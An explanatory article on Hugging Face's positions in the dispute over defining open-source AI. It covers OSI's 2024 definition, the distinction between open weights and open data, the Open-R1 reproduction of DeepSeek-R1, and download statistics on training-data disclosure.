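# Hugging Face in the debate over what counts as open-source AI

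## What "open source" means for software and for an AI model

The company Hugging Face runs the main public platform for sharing AI models. Developers upload models that anyone can download, and much of the industry calls these models "open-source AI". That name is disputed. In software, "open source" has a fairly exact meaning, and many popular models don't meet it, either because the developer withheld part of what went into them or because the licence forbids certain uses. Hugging Face's staff have argued about this in research papers, public statements and the company's submissions to governments.

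### The idea in software

Programmers write software as source code, which people can read. A compiler translates it into machine instructions, which a computer can run but people can hardly read or change. A firm that distributes only the machine instructions keeps control of the program, because its customers can use it but cannot easily find out what it does, repair it or adapt it.

The free-software movement began as an objection to that control. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* lists four freedoms that every user of a program should have: to run it for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to distribute modified versions. People usually shorten these to use, study, modify and share.

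The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit founded in 1998, maintains the best-known test of whether a program's licence grants such freedoms. OSI derived the test's ten points from the guidelines of Debian, a free operating system. *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) forbids a licence to discriminate against any person or group (point 5) or to rule out any field of endeavour (point 6). A program whose licence bars its use in business or genetic research, OSI's examples for point 6, is therefore not open source under this definition.

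OSI applies these rules strictly. For example, some countries, including the United States, restrict the export of certain software. An open-source licence may remind users of such a law, but it may not contain the restriction. OSI takes this position because it wants the widest possible range of people to contribute and wants commercial users in the community.

Point 2 matters just as much for AI. The developer must supply the source code in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying the program. Deliberately scrambled code and the half-translated output of an intermediate tool do not count.

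### Why the idea does not carry over directly

An AI model has no source code in quite that sense. Its developers write code, but that code mostly describes the architecture (the arrangement of calculations the model performs) and the training procedure. In training, a computer runs a very large body of text, images or other data through the architecture and adjusts the weights, billions of numbers in a large model, until the output is good enough. What the model can do depends on these weights, which developers don't write by hand.

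For someone who wants to understand a model, its weights are like a compiled program, since a machine produced them and people cannot read them. On that analogy, the source would be the training data together with the training code. The weights are more like source code for a developer who wants to adapt the model. Developers often do this without the original data by fine-tuning the finished weights, which means training them a little further on a smaller dataset for a particular job.

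The Open Source Initiative (OSI), in *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, contrasts AI models with the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. People wrote the kernel's source code, and developers can read it and reliably rebuild the running program from it. The makers of a large language model, however, may struggle to reproduce their own training run. In March 2024, Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, told MIT Technology Review for *The tech industry can’t agree on what open-source AI means* that a person needs only the source code to tinker with software, whereas the ingredients they need from an AI model depend on what they are trying to do.

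### The parts of a model

When OSI's volunteers tried to settle which ingredients matter, they started from a list of about fifteen components, which the Open Source Initiative took from a Linux Foundation project called the Model Openness Framework. A developer can publish or withhold each of them separately. Grouped more coarsely, with the licence added, they are:

- The weights, along with the architecture and the code for running the model. With these a recipient can run the model on their own machines, without sending data to the developer, and can fine-tune it. They learn very little about what went into the training.
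- The training data. A recipient can search it for private, copyrighted or biased material, or check whether it contains the answers to a test on which the model scored well. They can also take things out and train a new model on the remainder.
- The data-processing code. This is easy to overlook, but a heap of raw web pages is some distance from what the developer actually trained on. With the code, a recipient can see how the developer filtered the raw material and can put other data through the same steps.
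- The training code and its settings. Given the data and enough computing power as well, a recipient can attempt to repeat the training or alter the recipe. Without the original data they can still train a similar model on data of their own.
- The documentation, such as a research paper, a description of the data, or a model card (a short account of what a model is for and where it fails). It helps people decide whether to use the model. Nobody can run a model from its documentation, and few developers write enough for anyone to rebuild one.
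- The licence. It adds no technical ability at all, but it settles what a recipient may lawfully do with everything else: sell a product, pass on a modified copy, work in a particular field.

Two models can therefore both be free to download but have little else in common. The minimum level of openness is usually called "open weights", which means that people can download the weights, regardless of what the developer discloses about the data and code.

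Developers can do a lot with open weights alone. They have built more than 170,000 models on top of Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on Hugging Face's own figures. But even a complete set of a model's parts is of limited use to anyone who cannot pay for a training run. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, told MIT Technology Review that the data and computing power behind leading models are deeper barriers for small players, however open the models are.

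### OSI's definition for AI

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October 2024, at a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. OSI (2024) called it a first stable version and a starting point. Version 1.0 was still current when OSI published *ATO 2026* (2026), an account of a talk at the same conference two years later.

The Open Source Initiative keeps the four freedoms almost unchanged in the OSAID. People must be able to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without modifications. The OSAID also keeps the idea, from point 2 of the software definition, that recipients need the preferred form for making modifications. For a machine-learning system, the developer has to provide that form under three headings.

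*Data information* means enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the data, including any they cannot share, and explain where it came from, what it covers, and how they obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it. They must also list all the data that is publicly available or that third parties supply, even for a fee, and say where to get it.

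*Code* means the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data. It must carry a licence that the Open Source Initiative (OSI) has approved. Requiring the training code goes further than the rule for software, where a developer need not supply a compiler. OSI justifies the difference by saying that compilers are standardised and training code is not.

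*Parameters* means the weights and other configuration settings, which must be released under OSI-approved terms. OSI chose "terms" over "licences" because it is unclear whether copyright covers weights. If it does not, there may be nothing to license, but the developer must still state that the weights are free for everyone.

The "data information" that OSI's definition requires is a description of the training data, so a developer can withhold medical records, for instance, and still qualify by describing them thoroughly. In its answers to questions about the definition, OSI is somewhat stricter than the text, saying that developers must share any training data that others may legally copy, modify and reshare. The most contentious issue in drafting the definition was whether a description can ever replace the data.

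The same requirements apply to someone who releases only part of an AI system. Under the OSAID, a developer who publishes only the weights may not call them "open source weights", however permissive the licence, because the data information and training code must be released too.

OSI also had volunteers try out drafts of the definition on thirteen systems whose makers described them as open. Five models passed:

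- Pythia, from the non-profit research group EleutherAI
- OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2)
- Amber and CrystalCoder, both from the LLM360 project
- T5, from Google

Three others (BLOOM, Starcoder2 and Falcon) would probably have passed with different licences or legal terms. Meta's Llama 2, X's Grok, Microsoft's Phi-2 and Mistral's Mixtral failed because they lacked required components, had incompatible legal terms, or both.

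This list is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the volunteers could not find the public documents they needed to finish their reviews, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) notes that LLM360 certified itself. OSI has since stressed that the results are not certifications and that it will approve only legal documents, not individual AI systems. Developers therefore have a published standard for calling a model open source, but OSI will not check whether they meet it.

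Few of the best-known developers meet the standard. In September 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* compared sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that OSI asks for. But it is possible to meet the standard. In the same publication, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, cites a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model.

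### What the label is worth

Few models qualify as open source, but companies still want the label, partly for the sake of their reputation. Zuzanna Warso of the non-profit Open Future told MIT Technology Review that "open source" has pleasant associations for many people, which makes the label an easy public-relations win. Critics call it open-washing when a product's terms or missing parts do not support the claim.

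Adoption probably matters more. Economists at Harvard Business School estimated that open-source software has saved companies almost $9 trillion in development costs, and part of its appeal is that a firm can build on it without negotiating first. A developer whose model is labelled open source can hope that firms will build on it just as readily. If enough outsiders do, the model may become the standard that everyone else adapts to. Warso cites Google's Android as an example, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg has given investors much the same reason for releasing software openly. When the definition of open source is loose, users have to read every licence. Maffulli thinks a definition that most of the industry respects would reduce friction and compliance costs for them.

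The label can also lighten a developer's legal duties, since the European Union's AI Act exempts certain open-source projects from some of its stricter requirements. This was one reason the Open Source Initiative (OSI) hurried to define open-source AI. It had first proposed to finish in 2025, but set a deadline of October 2024 because the partners it consulted feared that "open source AI" would become a generic term in the meantime, or that European regulators would write their own definition.

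### Hugging Face and its speakers

The methodological note *Hugging Face*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes the company's platform as a central repository for sharing models and datasets and tracking their versions. It holds more than 3 million public models, 1 million datasets and 1.5 million "Spaces", small applications that people can try in a browser, 凤凰网 reported on 1 December 2026. The 200 most popular models accounted for almost half of all downloads in the spring survey by Hugging Face (2026). The company sells subscriptions to organisations, so it has a commercial interest in developers sharing as many useful models as possible, whether or not they meet OSI's definition of open source.

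Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), announced in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* on 3 September that the chip maker had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Huang said the platform had more than 18 million users and promised that nobody would need Nvidia hardware to use it. Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the purchase is due to be completed in the first half of 2027. In late October, Stan (2026) wrote in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI.

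Hugging Face says it has no separate policy department. Researchers, engineers and lawyers do policy work alongside their other jobs, and they answer governments' requests for comment on AI rules in the company's name. Chief executive Clément Delangue has testified before the US Congress. In November 2023, Irene Solaiman gave evidence to the British House of Lords as head of global policy, and Margaret Mitchell submitted a statement to a US Senate forum as chief ethics scientist. Solaiman wrote the spring 2026 survey with Yacine Jernite, Lucie-Aimée Kaffee and Avijit Ghosh. Ghosh also wrote the autumn edition, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026), with Reynolds and others. Bruna Trevelin, whose views are discussed below, also works at the company. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, who no longer works there, spoke on one of the panels that opened OSI's inquiry into AI in 2022.

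## How Hugging Face distinguishes open weights, open data and open science

Hugging Face set out its terms most fully in March 2024, in a filing to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the agency that advises the US president on telecommunications. NTIA had asked for comments on AI models with "widely available" weights, and its first question was how to define "open" and "widely available". Hugging Face answered that each term needs its own definition. It used the narrower term "open-weight models" for models whose weights are widely available.

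### "Open" and "widely available"

Hugging Face asked NTIA to consider at least three components when defining "open": the datasets, the trained model, and the mechanisms for training and deploying it. It reasoned that developers shape a model's risks and benefits at every stage. For example, if a model treats one group worse than another, the cause may lie in the training data. Someone with only the weights can measure the bias but will struggle to find its cause.

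The company still considers weights especially important, because few researchers outside rich companies can afford to collect the data and train a large model. With finished weights, they can do any research that needs only the model. To measure a model's energy use, for instance, they have to run it on hardware they control, which they can't do through an API, a service that runs the model on the provider's computers. The provider can also switch to another version at any time, so a test may give different results a month later. Hugging Face's researchers developed tests for bias in image generators on models they could run themselves before applying the tests to commercial products.

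With open training data, people can also study how much private information a model has memorised, how much hateful material it learned from, and what the developer's filters did to the data. Hugging Face told NTIA that releasing training data, and especially test data, usually reduces risk on balance, though it named privacy and intellectual property as obstacles. It also asked for openness about process, such as who funded a project and why its members made their main choices. BigCode, a code-generation project that Hugging Face leads with the software firm ServiceNow, published this information, including what it paid the people who labelled its data.

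The company was less strict about data than its list of components suggests. It described projects as "fully open" if they published the weights and either gave access to the dataset or documented it extensively. A project could therefore withhold its data and still qualify, much as it could under the definition that OSI adopted seven months later.

Hugging Face thinks "widely available" should refer to the breadth of access as well as its scale. A developer could let an independent organisation approve research projects one by one, an arrangement called gating. Few people would then have the weights, but they could include auditors with no ties to the developer, who are well placed to find its mistakes. Conversely, millions of people can use a model through an API even when only its developer has the weights.

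Hugging Face wanted NTIA to distinguish the risks of the technology from the risks of releasing it in a particular way. That distinction suits a company whose business is hosting downloadable models, but it is sound, because a rule that covered only downloadable weights would miss harm from a closed model with far more users.

### The same scheme in other documents

The idea of degrees of openness predates the filing. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) ranked AI systems on six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access (through a website, say), API access, downloadable, and fully open. Downloadable systems differ from fully open ones mainly because their developers withhold other components, such as the training data. More openness makes a system easier to audit but harder to control. Solaiman described Meta's language model OPT-175B as downloadable, and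 described GPT-J (from EleutherAI) and BLOOM (a multilingual model from the BigScience research project) as fully open.

BLOOM doesn't quite fit the fully open level. Solaiman wrote that fully open systems cannot be gated, but researchers had to fill in a form to get access to BigScience's training corpus, and Hugging Face cited that form to NTIA as an example of gating. A system's licence also doesn't affect whether it counts as fully open, though BLOOM's licence kept it from passing OSI's trial.

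In June 2023, four months after Solaiman's paper, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives. In *Written Testimony of Clement Delangue* (2023), he listed models, training datasets and research breakthroughs as separate things that developers should make more accessible. He also called OPT "an open-source language model", although his colleague Solaiman had placed it a level below fully open.

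Delangue was even less precise in his spoken answers. When a congressman asked whether AI companies should pay for the copyrighted works they train on, he replied that open science and open source are part of the solution because they provide transparency, according to the transcript from the U.S. House of Representatives. With a "black box" system, he said, nobody can tell what copyrighted content went into it. Publishing the training data would reveal that content, but publishing only the weights would not.

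The filing on the US government's AI Action Plan, which Avijit Ghosh, Yacine Jernite and Solaiman submitted for the company in March 2025, is more careful. In it, Hugging Face (2025) credits two kinds of model with different security benefits:

- "Maximally open" models, whose developers disclose the training data and process in full. Inspectors can investigate them thoroughly enough to support a security certificate for critical uses.
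- "Open-weight" models. An organisation can run them on computers with no connection to any outside network, so its sensitive information never leaves the building.

Hugging Face wrote in *AI Policy @🤗* (2025), its public summary of the filing, that different security requirements call for different levels of openness. An agency with secret documents may need only the weights, while an inspector who has to rule out tampering with the training data needs much more.

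Solaiman and Jernite have also worked with outsiders on what people can do with a released model. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) separate availability (whether the developer has released a component) from accessibility (whether people have the money, skills and tools to use it). They estimate that running even a compressed version of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model locally requires at least $200,000 of chips. They call the model "open-weight" and note that people misuse the term "open source". The paper is weaker evidence of Hugging Face's position than a filing, since not every author endorsed everything in it.

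### What open science adds

Hugging Face calls itself an "open-source and open-science platform", and its staff use "open science" to mean publishing methods, data, code and results so that others can check, repeat and extend the research. If researchers release only a downloadable model, people can use and test it, but they can't find out whether the method works as its developers describe.

Mark Dingemanse, a researcher who ranks AI models by openness, makes the same connection in OpenUK's *Not all ‘open source’ AI models are actually open* (2024), arguing that work nobody can reproduce hardly counts as science.

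Tunstall (2025), a research scientist at Hugging Face, distinguished "open weights" from "open source" on a slide in a May talk, *DeepSeek-R1 and the Rise of Open Large Reasoning Models*. The slide required both the data and the training code to be available for a model to count as open source. Tunstall listed reproducibility and data contamination, where a model may have seen the test questions in training, among the problems with open weights. The data requirement is stricter than OSI's definition, which accepts a description of the data, and stricter than Hugging Face's own filing to NTIA. However, the slide is not company policy.

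### Rebuilding DeepSeek-R1

Tunstall's main example was DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights and a detailed technical report, but not the datasets or the training code.

The report outlines the method. DeepSeek started from its existing model, DeepSeek-V3, and first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. The model attempted problems, and a program rewarded answers that were correct and properly laid out. R1-Zero learned to break problems into steps and check its work, but its answers were often hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek therefore first fine-tuned the model on a small set of carefully written examples, then used further rounds of reinforcement learning and filtering.

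In Hugging Face's *Open-R1* (2025), the post that launched the project on 28 January, the company listed what outsiders still didn't know: how DeepSeek had put together its reasoning data, which training settings work best, and how much data and computing power the method needs. It planned to fill these gaps in three steps:

1. Reproduce the small models that DeepSeek had made by distillation, that is, by training them on R1's written-out solutions.
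2. Reproduce the reinforcement learning behind R1-Zero, which would require large new sets of problems in mathematics, reasoning and code.
3. Take a base model through the whole sequence, from fine-tuning to reinforcement learning.

Hugging Face declared step 1 complete on 26 May 2025. By then it had published 350,000 of R1's solutions in mathematics, coding and science, after checking them, along with a recipe for training a model on them. The result was OpenR1-Distill-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. The project's code page, Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025), compares its scores with those of DeepSeek's own distilled model, which started from the same base:

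| Test | Hugging Face's model | DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 52.7 | 51.3 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 89.0 | 93.5 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52.8 | 52.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 39.4 | 37.4 |

The two models score about the same, except that DeepSeek's is clearly better on MATH-500. The small leads in the other rows don't mean much. Elsewhere on the same page, Hugging Face reports a GPQA Diamond score of 50.5 for the same DeepSeek model, almost two points lower than in this table.

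The company calls Open-R1 "a fully open reproduction of DeepSeek-R1", but the reproduction is still unfinished. Hugging Face has marked only Step 1 as complete, and the last news entry on the page is from May 2025. The 350,000 solutions are also a substitute for DeepSeek's data. Nobody can use them to find out what R1 itself learned from, and Hugging Face could produce them only because it could run R1. The project started from one of Alibaba's Qwen models and did not rebuild the data behind that model either.

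A reader raised a related problem in a comment under the launch post. If a replication uses different data and settings and gets different scores, nobody can tell whether the data or the method caused the difference. A co-author of the post replied that DeepSeek had never released such material for its language models, so the team would have to make its best guesses.

The weights were enough for one useful check, however. Hugging Face ran DeepSeek's distilled models on the published tests and got scores reasonably close to those DeepSeek had reported. DeepSeek hadn't specified how many answers per question it sampled on each test, so Hugging Face had to guess. Thomas Wolf, the company's chief science officer, said in Tech Brew's *What DeepSeek has meant for open model developers* (2025) that the project had confirmed in certain ways that R1 was the real deal.

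### What the company publishes itself

Hugging Face has been more open with its own work than DeepSeek was with R1. FineWeb is its large collection of web text for pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model. An outside researcher interviewed in the Open Source Initiative's *Cailean Osborne* called FineWeb a good example of an open dataset because Hugging Face also released its processing code, evaluation results and very detailed documentation.

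The company also trains SmolLM, a family of small language models. In its Action Plan filing, Hugging Face presents SmolLM as evidence that small models can perform well with much less computing power. Small size also matters for open science, because far more people can afford to repeat the training of a small model than of a model as large as R1.

Hugging Face doesn't hold other developers to this standard. It told NTIA that it encourages documentation for everything on its platform but requires it only for items with more than 10,000 downloads. It also hosts DeepSeek's R1, and the 9.1 million downloads that Tunstall reported for the eight R1 models in a single month suggest that many developers are content with open weights.

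### Whether a scale blurs the line

A scale describes a release like R1 better than a yes or no can, since DeepSeek disclosed much about its method but very little about its data. Critics object that a developer who has published very little can still call a model open, because every release above the bottom of the scale is open to some degree. Osborne, who co-developed the Model Openness Framework (the source of the Open Source Initiative's list of components), dislikes the phrase "open source AI" for models that are only open-weight. Osborne told the Initiative that the exemptions in the EU's AI Act work only if everyone knows precisely which models count as open source.

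A scale of openness can still have a cutoff for what counts as open source. The European Open Source AI Index grades models by degree and puts DeepSeek's somewhere in the middle, but its researchers still conclude that DeepSeek is "at best 'open weights', not open source". Solaiman's gradient is also fairly strict about terms, calling a model "downloadable" if people can only download it.

I think this reply succeeds as long as each level keeps its own name, and Hugging Face's policy documents don't always manage that.

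The Action Plan filing and its summary use the terms "maximally open", "fully transparent", "strongly open" and "open and open-source" without definitions that distinguish them. Neither document mentions OSI's definition, which was then less than five months old.

### Delangue's usage in 2026

In a 2026 interview with Turing Post, an AI newsletter, Delangue was asked whether open models would ever catch up with closed ones. He used the narrow term in his answer, saying that comparing "open weights" with an API is like comparing an engine with a car, because the API provider adds tools and sometimes several other models. He also listed open-source models, open datasets and open libraries as separate things that small companies depend on.

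For most of the interview, though, he used "open source" for all of it. He said that only open source lets companies train and fine-tune models on their own data, although fine-tuning requires just the weights. He advises companies with closed products to "open-source small parts" of their work, such as a research paper, a partially public dataset or a small model. The advice is good, but it uses the term in the way that critics of the scale complain about, since almost any partial release would qualify as open source.

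Delangue's loose use of "open source" also affects his arguments. He warned that the United States would lose its lead in AI if it slowed down open source, and cited Google's release of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google mainly contributed a published research paper, so the example supports open science more directly than it supports releasing weights.

He also argued that open source improves cybersecurity because developers patch open-source repositories much faster than proprietary systems. But they can do so only because they can read the code, and they cannot read a model's weights in the same way. The company told NTIA that researchers with access to weights can discover some attacks before criminals use them widely, which is a more modest claim and easier to defend. Hugging Face gave the example of a technique for stealing part of a commercial model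 through its API, which researchers had developed with the help of Llama 2.

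## Whether a model can be open source without its training data

Many people in the open-source movement think the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) is wrong to accept a description in place of some training data. Their argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who calls something open source must supply it in the form people prefer for making changes.
2. For a trained model, that form includes the training data.
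3. So a model released without its training data is not open source.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) accepts that an open-source model must be released in the preferred form for modifying it, a requirement that comes from OSI's own definition of open-source software. The dispute is about whether that form includes the training data.

In *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2024) called the OSAID "terrible" eleven days after its release. He wrote that, for a neural network, "the training data is the source code", because the data is how the model gets programmed. The comparison has some merit, since a developer who wants a model that wasn't trained on certain books has to remove them from the data and train again, much as a programmer edits source code and recompiles it.

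### OSI's case for accepting a description

In its published answers, the Open Source Initiative accepts that training data is important for studying a model. But it says people don't usually use that data to modify one, since they can fine-tune the weights instead.

The Open Source Initiative's (OSI's) evidence comes partly from a vote in early 2024. Thirty-two volunteers, in four groups, examined BLOOM, Llama 2, Pythia and OpenCV (a computer-vision project) and voted on which components a person needs to use, study, modify and share each system. According to the OSI, components with more than twice the average number of votes counted as "required", and those with between 1.5 and 2 times the average as "likely required". The training code and weights were rated required, the data-processing code likely required, and the training datasets only "maybe required".

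This is fairly weak evidence. The Open Source Initiative concedes that it drew the line below "likely required" arbitrarily, to test whether a definition that didn't require the datasets would count models like Llama as open source. The trial on thirteen systems suggested that it would not. But a definition that excludes Llama can still be wrong about what a model's source is. Some participants also complained that voting was the wrong method and that the selection of volunteers was biased.

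OSI's legal argument is stronger. The Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, a defence of a 2024 draft, gives three examples:

- EleutherAI's Pythia models learned from the Pile, a public dataset that went offline after an allegation of copyright infringement. Sharing it appears to be legal in Japan, but its status in the European Union is unclear. If the data were required, Pythia might be open source only in Japan, or might have stopped being open source when the dataset disappeared.
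- The Allen Institute for AI released Dolma, the dataset behind its OLMo models, and later gave it a permissive licence. Dolma has much the same legal uncertainties as the Pile, although nobody had sued the institute when OSI wrote.
- In federated learning, several organisations train a model together while each keeps its data to itself. Hospitals might do this with patient records. Nobody ever assembles a dataset that could be released.

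OSI adds that a data requirement would penalize developers for being honest about their data. It suspects that closed developers trained on the same questionable material, which is much harder to prove when they don't publish their sources. OSI also considered requiring developers to release synthetic data in place of data they cannot share, but rejected this as expensive and untested at scale.

The final definition therefore treats data differently according to what the law allows. OSI's published answers describe four categories:

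| Category | What it covers | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, modify and reshare | Share it |
| Public | Data that others can inspect while it stays online | Say where to get it, and describe it in case it disappears |
| Obtainable | Data that others can get, possibly for a fee | Say where to get it |
| Unshareable | Data such as personal medical records | Describe it in detail |

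When data cannot be shared, a hospital should be able to build a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records. Users who distrust the unshared data can also retrain the model without it.

### The critics' answer

Critics can point out that fine-tuning is only one kind of change. The definition promises the freedom to modify a system "for any purpose", and some changes, such as removing a set of books, require the data. Lack of access to the data also limits the freedom to study a model. *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a post on OSI's own forum, cites Julia Ferraioli's argument that a system cannot provide the four freedoms without the data and a sure way to replicate it. It also cites O'Grady, who agrees and reports that many people with decades of open-source experience found the draft's data requirement insufficient.

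Legal obstacles explain why a developer withholds data, but they don't really answer the objection that users need it. A software company that isn't allowed to publish part of its source code can't normally call the whole program open source. OSI's best reply is that the free-software movement has made exceptions before. The GNU Project, for instance, allowed free programs to rely on nonfree system libraries because the compromise led to more free software.

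OSI denies that training data is equivalent to source code, but in the same set of answers it concedes that "all legally shareable data" is part of the preferred form for modifying a model. If shareable data belongs to that form, it is hard to see why unshareable data would be any less useful to someone changing the model. The critics therefore have the stronger argument about what the preferred form is. OSI's position makes more sense as an exception for data that cannot legally be shared.

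Schneier overstates what the Open Source Initiative (OSI) definition permits when he writes that it allows "secret training data and mechanisms". OSI's Stefano Maffulli replied under the post that developers must release all the code used to build the system and all the data they can legally share. He is right about the code, but the definition's text is less strict about the data. Schneier also suspected that industry had co-opted OSI, and Maffulli answered that Meta was vehemently opposing the definition.

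Judging whether a description is good enough is a harder problem. OSI doesn't say how close a copy has to be to count as "substantially equivalent", and even a model's own developers may struggle to repeat their training run. OSI gives the example of a model trained on data licensed from the discussion site Reddit. The model could qualify if another developer could build an equivalent one from the Reddit pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but testing this would mean paying for a training run.

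Schneier accepts that some useful models will depend on private data, and suggests calling them "open weights". Alek Tarkowski and Paul Keller take a similar but friendlier view in Open Future's analysis *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024). They agree with OSI that data and source code don't correspond exactly. But they argue that "open source" can apply to AI only by analogy, with datasets as the closest thing to a source, and they would keep the term for models with open data.

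They also think OSI's choice was probably the more pragmatic one. There isn't enough openly licensed material to train a large general-purpose model, so almost every open project depends on pages collected from the web. A strict standard would protect the openness of data but cover few models. They would have preferred several tiers, with open data required for the top tier.

Using "open weights" as a substitute is a problem because the term already covers models whose developers disclose nothing about the data. A hospital that published its training code and a full account of its records would get the same label as a company that published only its model's weights. A tiered standard avoids this problem, but OSI wanted a yes-or-no definition.

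### Where Hugging Face stands

In a March 2024 filing to the US government, Hugging Face named datasets as one of three components of openness but accepted extensive documentation in place of access to them. This position is much closer to OSI's than to Schneier's. When OSI released its definition, Delangue welcomed it in The Verge as helpful to the debate about openness and singled out the role of training data, but his remark leaves open whether a good description can replace the data.

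Hugging Face's part in the drafting is hard to measure. OSI lists it among the employers of people who joined the process, but says they joined "in a personal capacity" and that their employers' involvement varied. No one is listed as working for Hugging Face in the four voting groups, among the reviewers of the thirteen systems, or at OSI's October 2024 workshop on training data.

Yacine Jernite, who heads machine learning and society at Hugging Face, influenced the wider discussion. Jernite also helped coordinate the data work for BigScience, the project behind BLOOM, according to the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Yacine Jernite*. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI credits a conversation with Jernite and three others for most of the contents of his Interconnects blog post, *On the current definition of open-source AI*. Lambert calls the data rule a reasonable compromise,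 since a definition can't require developers to break the law. Jernite may not share all of Lambert's conclusions.

Shortly before the launch, OSI put up a page on the Hugging Face platform to invite users to review, endorse and adopt the definition, and to discuss how developers reuse and document training data. On the page, OSI describes Hugging Face as playing "a key role" in promoting open-source principles. The page's presence on the platform does not mean that the company endorsed the definition.

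Hugging Face was not among the endorsers that OSI announced at the launch, who included EleutherAI, LLM360, Mozilla and Bloomberg. On 27 April and 5 July 2026, OSI's *Endorser organizations* page had no statement of support from the company, or from Delangue, Jernite, Solaiman, Ghosh or Kaffee. Their absence doesn't show that they oppose the definition. Endorsers also don't necessarily agree with all of it. The Open Source Business Alliance, a German trade association, endorsed the OSAID but wrote that fully open data would be an even better foundation.

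The Open Source Initiative's (OSI) report on the drafting of its open-source AI definition says it had begun talks with Hugging Face and others about applying the definition in practice. In January 2025, OSI's *Data Governance in Open Source AI* acknowledged that the drafting had shown a need for more work on the ethics and law of sharing data. OSI's *Open Source AI Fellowship Announced at UN Open Source Week* describes workshops that will explore possible revisions to the definition.

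### How many downloads the data rule affects

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) measures how much training data developers release, using Hugging Face's internal download records from June 2020 to August 2025. Four of its nine authors were Hugging Face staff. Kaffee co-led the project, and Solaiman, Ghosh and Jernite were senior advisers. The paper is therefore evidence of what these staff were willing to publish, but it isn't a statement of company policy.

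The full dataset covers 851,000 models and 2.2 billion downloads. For questions that the records alone couldn't answer, the team selected the 200 most downloaded models in each week, a total of 2,875 different models and about half of all downloads. Four paid annotators read the documentation for each model. They marked the training data as "disclosed and available" only if the developer had named the main datasets and all of these were public.

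These are the shares of downloads, among the annotated models, that went to each group:

| Training data | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed and available | 79.3% | 58.5% | 53.5% | 39.8% |
| Disclosed but unavailable | 2.1% | 1.2% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
| Not disclosed | 9.8% | 23.4% | 31.6% | 43.1% |

The columns don't add up to 100%. The annotators had a fourth label, for developers who gave only general information such as "web data", and it presumably accounts for most of the remainder.

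Longpre and colleagues conclude that in 2025, downloads of open-weight models overtook downloads of "truly open source" models that meet OSI's definition for the first time (43.1% to 39.8%). But the annotators' test for data is stricter than OSI's in one respect, because a detailed description of data that can't be shared isn't enough to pass.

Counting the "disclosed but unavailable" models as open source raises the open-source group's 2025 share from 39.8% to 42.7%. Models with undisclosed data still have a larger share, but only by 0.4 percentage points. Some of the reclassified models still wouldn't qualify as open source, since a list of sources doesn't explain how the developer selected and filtered the data.

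The disagreement between Schneier and OSI therefore affects at most 2.9% of these downloads. Developers of popular models mostly either used public data or said little about what they used. Few used private data and described it in detail, which is the case OSI wrote its exception for. The exception may matter more in medicine, but specialised hospital models are unlikely to be among the 200 most downloaded in any week.

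In other respects the count is looser than the OSAID, because the "truly open source" figure doesn't take training code or legal terms into account. The same study found that 31.2% of downloads in 2025 went to models with no documented licence and another 9.7% to models with an acceptable-use policy, which OSI's rules exclude. The published shares don't show how many of these models had disclosed their data, so the open-source share could be anywhere from about 2%, if nearly all of them had, to 42.7%, if none had. Checking the training code could lower it further.

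The count is further complicated by adapted models, which the annotators judged only on the data used to adapt them. A version of Llama fine-tuned on a public dataset could get the label "disclosed and available", although Meta has not released Llama's original training data. Lambert points out that such a model would fail the OSAID because its base is not open source.

The rule can also err in the other direction. The annotators' instructions give the example of a model built on BERT, an older Google language model with public training data. If the new developer mentions no additional data, the model counts as "not disclosed". The same rule applies to copies compressed to run on cheaper hardware. Compressed models grew from 3.8% of downloads in 2024 to 12.2% in 2025, so part of the rise in undisclosed data may come from people repackaging models. Many of the original models probably didn't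 disclose their data either, and the rule makes no difference for copies of those.

Downloads are a rough measure of use. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download of a model per user per day, but automated software still inflates the numbers. For example, vLLM, a program for running models, regularly downloads one of Meta's old OPT models for automated tests. Conversely, a company can download a model once and serve it to millions of people. Longpre and colleagues say their figures are better suited to showing broad trends than precise numbers.

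The fall from 79.3% to 39.8% is too large for a few mislabelled models to explain, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the same developers became more secretive. Until 2022, most downloads were of small models for classifying or searching text, many of them descended from BERT. Users have since moved to chatbots and image generators, whose makers have more commercial reasons to keep their data private and more to fear from copyright suits.

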